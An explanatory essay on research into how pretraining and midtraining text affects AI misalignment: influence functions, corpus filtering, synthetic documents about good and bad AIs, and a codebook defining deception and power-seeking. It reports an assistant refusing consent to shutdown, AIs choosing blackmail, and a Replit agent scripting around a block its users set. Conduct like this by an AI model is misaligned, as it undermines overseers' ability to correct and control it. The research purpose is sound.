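Write *θ* for all the parameters, *z* for a training document, and *f* for the output of interest, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain reply. The influence of the document on the output is

influence = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The calculation is easiest to follow from right to left.

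1. *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the document. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters the other way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
2. **H**, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, **H**⁻¹, shrinks any change that would make the model much worse at predicting everything else.
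3. ∇*f* lists how fast the output would change with each parameter. Combining it with the result of the second step gives a single number, which is positive if extra weight on the document makes the reply more likely.

In an invented example, a model has two parameters, and its training corpus includes a castaway's diary and a printer manual. The model's reply is a refusal to be shut down. Both parameters affect the reply equally, so ∇*f* = (1, 1). The diary pushes only on the first parameter and the manual only on the second. The rest of the corpus depends heavily on the second parameter, so the curvature is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

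| Document | ∇*L* | Influence if we ignore **H** | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castaway's diary | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Printer manual | (0, −4) | 4 | 1 |

The manual has a stronger direct effect, perhaps because it is full of the words "shut down". But the other documents counteract that effect, so the diary has twice the manual's influence overall. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, adding a second copy of the diary would raise the log-probability of the refusal by about 2/1,000, which makes the refusal about 0.2% more likely.

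For a real model, the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can calculate its inverse exactly. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each layer separately, and included only one type of layer. They also had to calculate a gradient for every document they considered. Doing this for the entire corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining.

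### HAL and the man in the desert

In the best-known result of this work, a user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied that it did not consent, and that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue for as long as possible. Grosse and colleagues searched for the pretraining text that had most increased the probability of this reply.

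For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from the sequel to *2001*, in which the crew are about to leave the computer HAL behind. HAL says he is sorry they can't stay and asks why, and one of the crew starts to believe that HAL is lonely. The second most influential passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, who is too weak to crawl away from a snake and drinks some wiper fluid. In a separate search, limited to documents that shared words with the conversation, the top result was a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses.

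The smallest model, with 810 million parameters, gave very different results. Its top passages included one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and one about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". These passages share only words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply. Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern in other cases, with larger models drawing on text related by theme. They call the shutdown case a striking example of abstract generalisation, because an AI's objection to being switched off seems to come partly from a human's will to survive.

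If that is right, it is a problem for an audit that counts only text about AI. Being shut down is about as specific to machines as a situation can be, yet a story with no machine in it still came second. The story would not count as human template text either, since the man in the desert only wants to live and doesn't deceive anyone or seek power. An auditor who wanted to include everything that might teach a model to resist shutdown would have to count stories about shipwrecks and illness, and most war novels.

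But that is only one passage on one list, and Grosse and colleagues describe the other influential passages for this reply as largely science fiction about humanlike AIs. They examined two more replies in which the assistant played a misaligned AI. In one, it planned to make as many paperclips as possible and to defend its factory against attempts to stop production. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said the assistant didn't give this sort of plan when asked about staplers. In the other reply, it announced that its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. The top passages for both replies were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI.

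They also ran the calculation on smaller models that had only been pretrained, whereas the replies came from a larger assistant that had been through post-training. They say their results concern how pretraining makes a model able to give such a reply, rather than why the finished assistant gave that one over others.

### What a list of top documents leaves out

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus. For most of their results, they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which would be roughly a thirtieth of C4. They think they probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they found. They also left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they weren't sure whether such results were errors.

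A more serious drawback for the dispute about human text is that a ranking shows which individual documents have the most influence, while the auditor wants to know about whole categories. In an invented example, a million documents about people each raise the log-probability of a reply by 0.00001, and fifty documents about AI each raise it by 0.05. The documents about people contribute 10 in total and those about AI contribute 2.5. But the top fifty are all about AI, so an auditor who read only those would conclude that human text had no effect.

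Something like this may happen in practice. Grosse and colleagues measured a passage's influence on a reply using a scale where 1 means that one more copy of the passage would make the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1 for the eight replies they plotted. They infer that the model learned each reply from a great many passages together. They also point out that if a model had learned to plan in general, the influence might be spread over so many examples that none would stand out. The same could be true of what a model learns from ordinary stories about people.

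The influence was somewhat concentrated, though. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. So a large part of the influence could come from a small and specialised part of the corpus, which would help the case for counting only text about AI. The remaining 48% to 88% came from the other 99% of passages, and nobody sorted those by subject.

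These numbers may also be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the corpus. An influence function estimates the effect of slightly changing a document's weight, close to the parameters the model ended up with, rather than what the model would have been like if it had never seen the document. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations that happen during training. Learning what people are like could well involve such reorganisations, and it would happen early. By the end of training, one more story about a liar may have almost no influence because the model has already learned what it can from such stories.

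Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argue that changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

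At least one surprising prediction held up. In Grosse's calculations, a sentence like "The first president was George Washington" influenced the model's answer to a question about the first president, but a sentence that put Washington's name first had essentially no influence. Grosse said in his talk that other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts in one order and tested it in the other, and the model did no better than chance. So the method can reveal facts about how models learn, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact ranking of HAL and the man in the desert.

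### Attribution since 2023

Later work has tried to stop influence functions from favouring documents that merely share words with the output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple keyword matching found the source of a fact as well as influence methods did. The paper replaces ∇*f* in the formula, the gradient of a particular reply, with the gradient of a concept's activation inside the model. The concept is a direction such as the persona vector for "evil". The calculation then estimates which documents make the model more evil, rather than which make it more likely to produce one particular evil sentence.

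They tested this on two open models with four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad (misaligned opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics). They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the model, and had another model score its answers for evil. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the score was about 10%, compared with about 1% when training on all the examples.

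One of their examples shows how the choice of method can affect an auditor's conclusions. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence traced it to examples about slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime. These are mostly about what people do to each other, which fits the argument for counting human text. But the training examples came from a fine-tuning set of misaligned opinions, so the result doesn't show what the model learned from books and web pages in pretraining.

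Kowal and colleagues also tried a much faster method, which only measures how strongly each document activates the concept. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. At those rates and on the same hardware, 10 million examples would take about a week instead of more than four months. The faster method worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with the mistakes in mathematics. It also doesn't measure whether a document taught the model anything new. Vetter and colleagues chose their documents about villains in much the same way, and training on the documents themselves had little effect.

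Paulo and colleagues published the most detailed attribution of emergent misalignment in September 2026. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, and asked it 44 questions ten times each. With the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
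|---|---|
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

So some bad advice does more damage than other bad advice, and the amount matters less than one might expect. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. By choosing the 5% according to influence, Paulo and colleagues could get a misalignment rate as high as 60% or as low as 20%. These results come from fine-tuning, and pretraining may work differently, but here a count of bad examples would have been a poor guide to the model's behavior.

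How harmful an example looked did not reliably indicate its influence either. Paulo and colleagues scored the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, and removing those rated most harmful made no significant difference. They also had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. The influential examples tended to be moderately more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. An auditor of a pretraining corpus would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale, because any taxonomy sorts documents by qualities a reader can recognise.

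The most influential examples also differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues compared different models' rankings, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the advice about cars, and some were negative for the other two subjects. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had higher correlations, from 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor therefore couldn't calculate each document's influence once and use the results for every model trained on the same corpus.

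### The comparison nobody has made

No one appears to have published a comparison between the total influence of all the human template text in a corpus and that of all the text about AI. This would be the obvious way to settle which kind of text matters more. Grosse and colleagues searched pretraining text but described only the highest-ranked passages in each list. The two studies from 2026 measured the influence of fine-tuning examples, so they don't show whether novels or robot stories matter more in pretraining.

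The sum would be hard to get right even with enough computing power. According to the curve Grosse and colleagues fitted to the shutdown case, influence is so uneven that its standard deviation is infinite. A few rare documents could therefore dominate the total for either category, and a large sample might miss them. Documents can also have negative influence, so the many passages about people who cling to life and the many about people who accept death calmly might largely cancel out in their effect on the shutdown reply. Adding up the separate effects of a million documents also doesn't give the effect of removing them all, since the model might learn the same things from whatever remained.

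The result could also depend on the method. Kowal and colleagues found that methods based on gradients and methods based on activations seem to measure different kinds of influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. People on either side of the dispute about human text could also do this in good faith, by stopping at the first method that gave the answer they expected.

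## How strong is the case for counting only text about AI?

Changing a corpus and retraining the model shows how text affects the model more directly than tracing influence back to particular documents. Several groups have done this for text about AI, but apparently nobody has done it for text about human deception and power-seeking. Supporters of counting only text about AI can therefore cite retraining experiments, while their critics mostly rely on features inside models and on models fine-tuned to act like villains. That is a real advantage, but an experiment that changes only the text about AI can't show that human text has no effect.

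### Retraining without text about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with most of its text about AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text. The documents for one of these two models described AIs that misbehaved, while those for the other described AIs that behaved well.

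The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each with a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the documents' effect carries over to new situations.

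These are the misalignment rates before post-training:

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AIs throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AIs at the end only | 73.5% | 67.9% |
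| Extra text about well-behaved AIs at the end only | 0.9% | 0.6% |

For the last two rows, the researchers trained the ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents.

All of these models except the filtered one were trained on the same novels, court reports and business books, yet their misalignment rates ranged from under 1% to over 73%. This is the best evidence for concentrating on text about AI. On the question of what an AI would do, half a billion tokens about AIs can outweigh all the text about people in a model's training data.

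However, the synthetic documents had an unusual advantage because they closely matched the test. The full collection contained about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question. Ordinary text about AI is much less focused, and the filtered model is a better guide to its effect.

### What the filter caught

Tice and colleagues' filter flagged any document that contained a term such as *Skynet*, *OpenAI* or *large language model*. It also flagged documents that contained, anywhere in the text, both a word for an intelligent machine, such as *robot*, and a negative word, such as *dangerous* or *manipulates*. To test the filter, they labelled 529 documents by hand. They wanted it to catch all 230 of those that showed AIs or similar beings misbehaving or in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the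 midtraining data.

Much of this text probably had little to do with misbehaving AIs, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. One flagged document reports on a public discussion of military ethics. Another is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course before a guest remarks that humans would be in genocidal conflict with any equally intelligent species. *Transformer* was another term that flagged a document at once, so the filter probably removed some articles about electricity substations.

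The filtering must also have removed some text about human deception or power-seeking, such as spy novels that mention a robot. The researchers then repeated remaining documents to keep the corpus the same size. So the fall from 45% to 31% is the combined effect of these changes, although the removal of text about AI is still the most likely reason for it.

### The remaining 31%

The filtered model was trained on very little text about AIs lying to their makers and a huge amount about people lying to each other. It still picked the misaligned option 31% of the time on the article questions, and a supporter of counting human text might attribute this to the text about people.

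The test can't support that conclusion. Each question has only two options, so a model that guesses will pick the misaligned one half the time. If a model guessed on 62% of the questions and chose the aligned option on the rest, its misalignment rate would be 31% without any inclination to deceive. The misaligned options also come with plausible reasons and would help an agent with almost any goal, so a small model might choose them because they sound sensible. Most importantly, Tice and colleagues didn't vary the amount of human text, so nobody knows how much of the 31% came from it.

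One could even argue the reverse. With most of the text about AI removed, the model had to base its answers largely on what it knew about people, and it picked the aligned option more often than the ordinary model. Perhaps the people in the corpus are better role models for these situations than the AIs, though the experiment doesn't test this either.

The ordinary model's rate of 45% and the 51% rate after extra text about misbehaving AIs are both close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference may show only that the model lost a weak preference for behaving well. The 73.5% rate is much better evidence that text about misbehaving AIs can make a model prefer the bad option.

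The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. Their error bars reflect differences between eight versions of the prompt, not between training runs. They cite research suggesting that repeated runs tend to give similar results, and a gap of 14 to 18 points on two sets of questions probably isn't due to chance. But a repeat would still be useful, because the misalignment rate of the model with extra text about misbehaving AIs fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of such text hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

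### Telling a model that it is an AI

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues trained all the models on the same conversations and preferences, including some safety examples. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model had a misalignment rate of 34% on the article questions, compared with 28% for the filtered model and 9% for the model given extra text about good AIs throughout pretraining. The model given extra text about bad AIs throughout pretraining had a rate of 21%, lower than the ordinary model's, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away.

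The results with other instructions say more about which kind of text matters. These are the misalignment rates on the textbook questions after post-training:

| Model | No mention of being an AI | "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 24.6% | 25.7% |

Telling the ordinary model that it was an AI assistant made it choose the misaligned option almost ten points more often, while the same sentence barely affected the filtered model. On the article questions, the increase was six points for the ordinary model and less than one for the filtered model. One would expect this if an ordinary corpus teaches a model bad things about AIs in particular. Human text can't easily explain the difference, because both models were trained on a similar amount of it.

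Other tests in the study give less support to counting only text about AI. Before post-training, the researchers gave the models a personality questionnaire. In one question, a user asks whether it's okay to destroy a rival's business as payback, and the possible replies include hacking the rival's systems and spreading rumours. The filtered model chose Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic replies more often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its choices were closer to guesses. Whatever the reason, the model trained without text about AI gave better answers to dilemmas about AI but worse answers to questions like this one. Post-training then removed most of the differences in personality.

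The researchers also fine-tuned all four models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and none of the corpora protected a model from emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model generated the claim that men should hold most of the decision-making power in all aspects of life. Removing AI villains from the training text evidently still leaves a model with many other villains to draw on, presumably from text about people.

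### Huckleberry Finn's AI companion

Much of the deception that an auditor of human text would count is in novels, so it matters whether a model learns conduct from stories as readily as from other text. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories about good role models, adding each during midtraining to a model with a filtered corpus. The first collection (881 million tokens) contained 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI. In their version of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The second (346 million tokens) contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a newly invented token.

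Neither worked nearly as well as their main synthetic documents. They suggest this may be because the main documents closely resembled the test questions and were mostly about what the AI decided and why, whereas much of a story is scenery, plot and other characters. They also suggest that a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a choice about its own successor.

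This weakens the case for counting human fiction. If stories about good AIs do little to change how a model expects an AI to behave, stories about bad people would probably do even less per token. But corpora contain far more fiction about people than either collection had about AIs, so a weak effect could still add up.

However, one result hints that a model can learn how to behave from fiction about a character that nobody calls an AI. When the researchers told the model trained on the stories that it was the virtuous being in them, it chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model trained on the stories also benefited from a filtered corpus.

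### A larger model and more realistic tests

The models in that study were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and left a third unchanged. Then they trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

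On Tice's own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller and all three scored better than Tice's models. In tests that were less like the documents, that order did not hold. On five of OpenAI's seven chat tests, it made little difference whether a copy was trained on text about good or bad AIs. The copy trained on text about good AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on text about bad AIs did better on difficult trade-offs in areas such as health and law. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither.

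The researchers also tested the copies on tasks in which a model acts on its own, including coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on text about good AIs did best on a test of whether it would falsify logs and worst on a test of checking long documents. On average, the three copies didn't differ significantly.

One of the chat tests looks for deception close to the everyday kind that human text might teach. OpenAI selected real ChatGPT conversations, with identities removed, in which models tended to deceive the user. Each copy wrote the next reply, and another model searched its reasoning for signs of deception. The copy trained on text about honest AIs did about as well as the one trained on text about dishonest AIs.

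If this holds more widely, an auditor might be able to use a count of text about AI to predict how a model answers questions about AI dilemmas, but not much about its other behaviour. That would be a serious weakness in an AI-only count, but it doesn't follow that counting human text would do better. All three copies came from the same pretrained model, so they had been trained on the same human text. OpenAI also suggests reasons for the weak effect that don't involve human text. It may have used too few documents, or used them too late in training. Both kinds of document also seemed to improve some scores, so they may have worked mainly by making alignment more prominent to the model.

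### Blackmail and good advice

Kutasov and colleagues had more success at Anthropic. They used documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should think and behave, and added stories about admirable AIs. A large, carefully prepared mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model must have learned something more general than a rule against it.

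In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the improvement from documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good responses. That may be because the rewards were for harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's were for solving problems. Another difference is that Anthropic's documents discussed the principles Claude is supposed to hold, while OpenAI's described particular choices by fictional AIs. Either difference could explain why the two companies got such different results.

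Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to a gap in the safety training. They also considered whether that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the model had picked it up from training on other tasks. They reject both explanations, partly because better safety examples helped and further reinforcement learning didn't make the behaviour worse. It is still uncertain where the model learned blackmail, since stories about good AIs might help whatever the source.

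To test whether science fiction caused the blackmail, researchers would have to remove it from the training text, retrain the model and see whether the blackmail stopped. They could also compare stories about good AIs with similar stories about good people, to see whether the character has to be an AI. Kutasov and colleagues came close to that second test. Because models know about characters largely from human psychology, the researchers wrote about 12,000 stories that demonstrated good "mental health", such as setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories were meant to show these human skills in an AI, but the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

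Their experiments with chat transcripts are more informative about whether lessons can carry over from people to an AI. They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI is tempted to do something unethical and doesn't. Although the situations were much like those in the tests, this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such transcripts.

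They then tried conversations in which the *user* has the dilemma. The user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens about AIs resisting temptation. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

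Training on dilemmas faced by people changed how the AI acted in its own dilemmas. This wouldn't have happened if the model had kept "how people should behave" strictly separate from "how AIs should behave", so the result is evidence against the view that human text has no bearing on an AI's conduct.

But the transcripts are very unlike a novel. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote the assistant's answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, not much better than the 22% before any of this training. The dilemmas were the same in both versions, so nearly all the benefit came from the assistant's answers, and a novel about a crooked banker contains no such answers. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that their documents about villains had little effect until a language model turned them into replies that the assistant could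 have written.

Some of the human dilemmas also involve machines. In the transcript that Kutasov and colleagues print as an example, a security specialist for a power grid wants automated defences to do more without waiting for human approval. The specialist has to decide how far to trust machines.

### Does pretraining matter enough to audit?

Both sides of the dispute assume that pretraining text has an important effect on what the finished assistant does. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenges this in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, calling pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment compared with post-training.

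The group describes a coding agent at the company Replit as an example of what training on hard problems can teach. The agent kept trying to edit a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade the users to edit the file for it. On this view, the agent did this because training had rewarded it for getting tasks done. The group expected this kind of training to grow from between 1% and 10% of the computing used to about half by 2026. It guesses that the influence on a model's values will grow along with the computing, but admits that the argument is loose.

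AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake articles about how often Claude exploits flaws in its tasks to earn rewards. Claude then exploited such flaws more often. Every kind of later training that dealt with the model's behaviour, rather than just the format of its answers, removed most of the effect. AI Futures Project concludes that predictions about AI become self-fulfilling only if they are very prominent in training and developers do little afterwards to correct the effect.

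The post dates from the time of Claude 4 and presents Claude 4 as an assistant that mostly behaves as its makers intended. Claude Opus 4's blackmail makes that example less convincing, at least if Anthropic is right that the safety training left a gap. In Tice's study, too, the model trained on extra text about good AIs still differed greatly from the ordinary one after post-training. OpenAI's results fit the group's view better.

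Newer evidence also supports counting only text about AI. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading voyages. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when doing so costs money. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the choices could reflect either following the charter or saving money. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

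The researchers then repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recall the rules, and it endorsed them in conversation about as often as before.

This is roughly what we would expect if training works like weighing evidence. Baines and colleagues also found that describing a rule was a weak substitute for demonstrating it. When the later examples omitted two of the charter's rules, midtraining on the charter raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the documents only described the rules. If ordinary corpora work the same way, the prevalence of any text, whether about AIs or people, will predict behaviour only where post-training gives no clear guidance.

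Midtraining comes late, however, and text included from the start of training may have a stronger effect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The comments are written as if by the future assistant, judging the preceding text by a written constitution. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining made better choices in moral dilemmas about AI, although its training hadn't covered those dilemmas. A model trained on the same comments only in midtraining didn't improve on them. Starting early gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points for a smaller model with less data, and 19 for the larger one.

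That is a reason not to dismiss pretraining, and it is also relevant to human text. Half of the documents with comments were harmful web pages and half were randomly selected harmless ones, so most were presumably not about AI. The model learned how an AI should act partly by reading an assistant's judgements of human affairs. As with Anthropic's advice transcripts, though, those judgements were written in the assistant's own voice.

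Minder and colleagues also trained a model that saw no comments and learned nothing from pages that a classifier had rated harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. They report no comparable improvement in the AI dilemmas for this model or any other trained without the comments. This experiment came closer than any other in these studies to removing human wrongdoing from pretraining, and its result supports leaving such text out of an audit. But the classifier rated documents for safety, not deception, and would probably have given David's lukewarm reference for Linda a perfect safety score.

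## Which human texts would count as deception or power-seeking?

If David wrote Linda a lukewarm job reference in which every sentence was true, but left out her best work and the fact that he wanted the job himself, some philosophers would say he deceived the company. Others would say he only withheld information from it. An auditor counting text about deception has to settle such cases beforehand in a codebook, a taxonomy detailed enough that two people would label the same passage the same way.

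### Deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. You can do this with a true statement, or without saying anything. Kant gives the example of someone who packs a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. In another example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call her reply a palter, and an auditor who looked only for false statements would miss it.

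They also treat "deceive" as a success verb, so you haven't deceived anyone until they believe you. That condition makes little sense for an audit. A story about a con man whose victim sees through him still shows how a con man thinks, so the codebook should count attempts. Here is a working definition:

A person deceives if they act or stay silent in order to make someone believe something false, or keep believing it, whether or not they succeed.

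The part about silence is controversial. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan count it as deception to let someone acquire or keep a false belief. For example, you might say nothing when a friend reads that your company's chief executive resigned for health reasons, although you know the company forced him out for mismanaging funds. They also count keeping someone from learning a truth, as when you hide part of a newspaper. Critics reply that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from wrongly thinking it is Riga. The working definition is a compromise in which silence counts as deception if it is meant to keep someone in a false belief, but not if it only leaves them ignorant. By this definition, David's silence about his own ambitions was deceptive if he knew the company took him for a neutral referee and wanted it to keep thinking so.

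*AI Deception* counts as deception any case in which someone gets a false belief that benefits the deceiver, regardless of intention. The survey therefore includes strategic silence, bluffs at poker, and feints, such as the false troop positions that the program AlphaStar showed its opponents in the game StarCraft II. This approach suits machines, whose intentions are hard to establish. But in text about people, the intention is often the easiest thing to find, because a novelist can simply state what a character intends. Requiring a benefit to the deceiver could also exclude a person who deceives a friend entirely for the friend's good.

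Bluffing is harder to settle because the players have agreed to it. The 17th-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought you can't lie to someone who has consented to hear untruths. The contemporary philosopher Thomas Carson argues similarly about two cynical negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits. When one says "That is the highest I can go", he isn't guaranteeing that it's true, so on Carson's account he isn't lying. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls the same sort of statement a bald-faced lie. These arguments are about *lying*, but a poker player who bluffs still wants the others to overestimate her hand, which is enough for deception under the working definition. A coder can label the bluff as deception and separately record that everyone agreed to the rules.

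### Manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to change Tonya's mind. He could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, nag her, make her feel guilty, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People would ordinarily call most of these tactics manipulation, but philosophers have had trouble finding what the tactics have in common.

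One proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits the attempt to make Tonya doubt herself, but she would almost certainly notice the nagging. Another is that manipulation tricks people into faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. Iago, the villain of *Othello*, is the standard example, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. But peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve trickery. Others therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as when a doctor makes it clear he'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most of them claim only that *some* manipulation works this way.

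Joel Rudinow got around the problem in 1978 by combining two of these ideas. In his view, people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Few coders will care whether the concept has a single essence, so a definition with an "or" in it is fine for a codebook:

> To manipulate someone is to try to influence their choice by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness, or applying pressure short of coercion.

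Under this definition, much deception is also manipulation, and a coder should use both labels where both apply. The definition also needs rules for borderline cases. Philosophers disagree about whether advertising manipulates people, and whether a cafeteria manager does so by putting the healthy food at eye level. If the codebook has no rule for advertising, each coder will make one up, and because the web contains so much advertising, their counts could differ enormously for that reason alone.

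### Betrayal and power-seeking

Carson's account of lying also suggests a way to define betrayal. He thinks a liar invites others to rely on what he says and then betrays that trust. People can invite trust in other ways too, such as by joining a conspiracy or getting married. A more general definition, which is a proposal rather than an established one, would be:

> A person betrays someone if they knowingly act against them in a matter where they had invited or accepted that person's trust.

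Betrayal in this sense needn't involve deception, because a general can change sides openly. It also includes some admirable acts. A bookkeeper who reports her employer's fraud to the police has acted against someone who trusted her, and coders who approve of what she did may be reluctant to call it betrayal. Telling coders to ignore the merits of the act, and to record separately whether the text approves of it, would make consistent labels easier to get.

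Strategic power-seeking needs a narrower definition than the words suggest, or it would cover every job application. This is also a proposal:

> A person seeks power strategically if they plan to gain or keep control over people, money or institutions by getting around someone who could refuse or limit that control.

An ordinary election campaign doesn't count, but a plan to postpone the election does. So does a resistance movement's plan to overthrow a dictator, which again shows why coders should record approval separately. The definition may still be too narrow for some purposes. A person who openly accumulates as much money and influence as possible doesn't have to get around anyone, but an auditor concerned about AI systems doing the same might want to count this behavior. The audit would then count most biographies of politicians and tycoons.

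### What else to record

An auditor using only these definitions would put a leaflet warning pensioners about telephone fraud in the same category as a fraudster's script. The experiments on language models suggest what else might be worth recording.

Coders should first note whether the actor is a person, a company, a government or an AI. This separates human template text from AI-specific text, which a list of terms can pick out only roughly. Some passages will belong to both groups, such as a story in which an engineer lies to investors about his robot.

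Coders should also note whether a text narrates the behaviour, advises the reader to do it, explains how to avoid it, analyses it from a distance, or is itself an instance of it, like a scam email. This matters because it isn't clear whether a model resembles the writers of its training text or the people they describe. A coder can only recognise a deceptive text if the deception is clumsy or already well known. A really good lie looks like an honest statement, so an audit will always undercount texts that are themselves deceptive.

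Coders also need to record the writer's attitude to the behaviour separately from whether it succeeds, because a writer can condemn a fraudster who gets rich and admire a rebel who is executed. This context may affect what a model learns, since models trained on insecure code didn't become broadly malicious when the training data explained that the code was for teaching.

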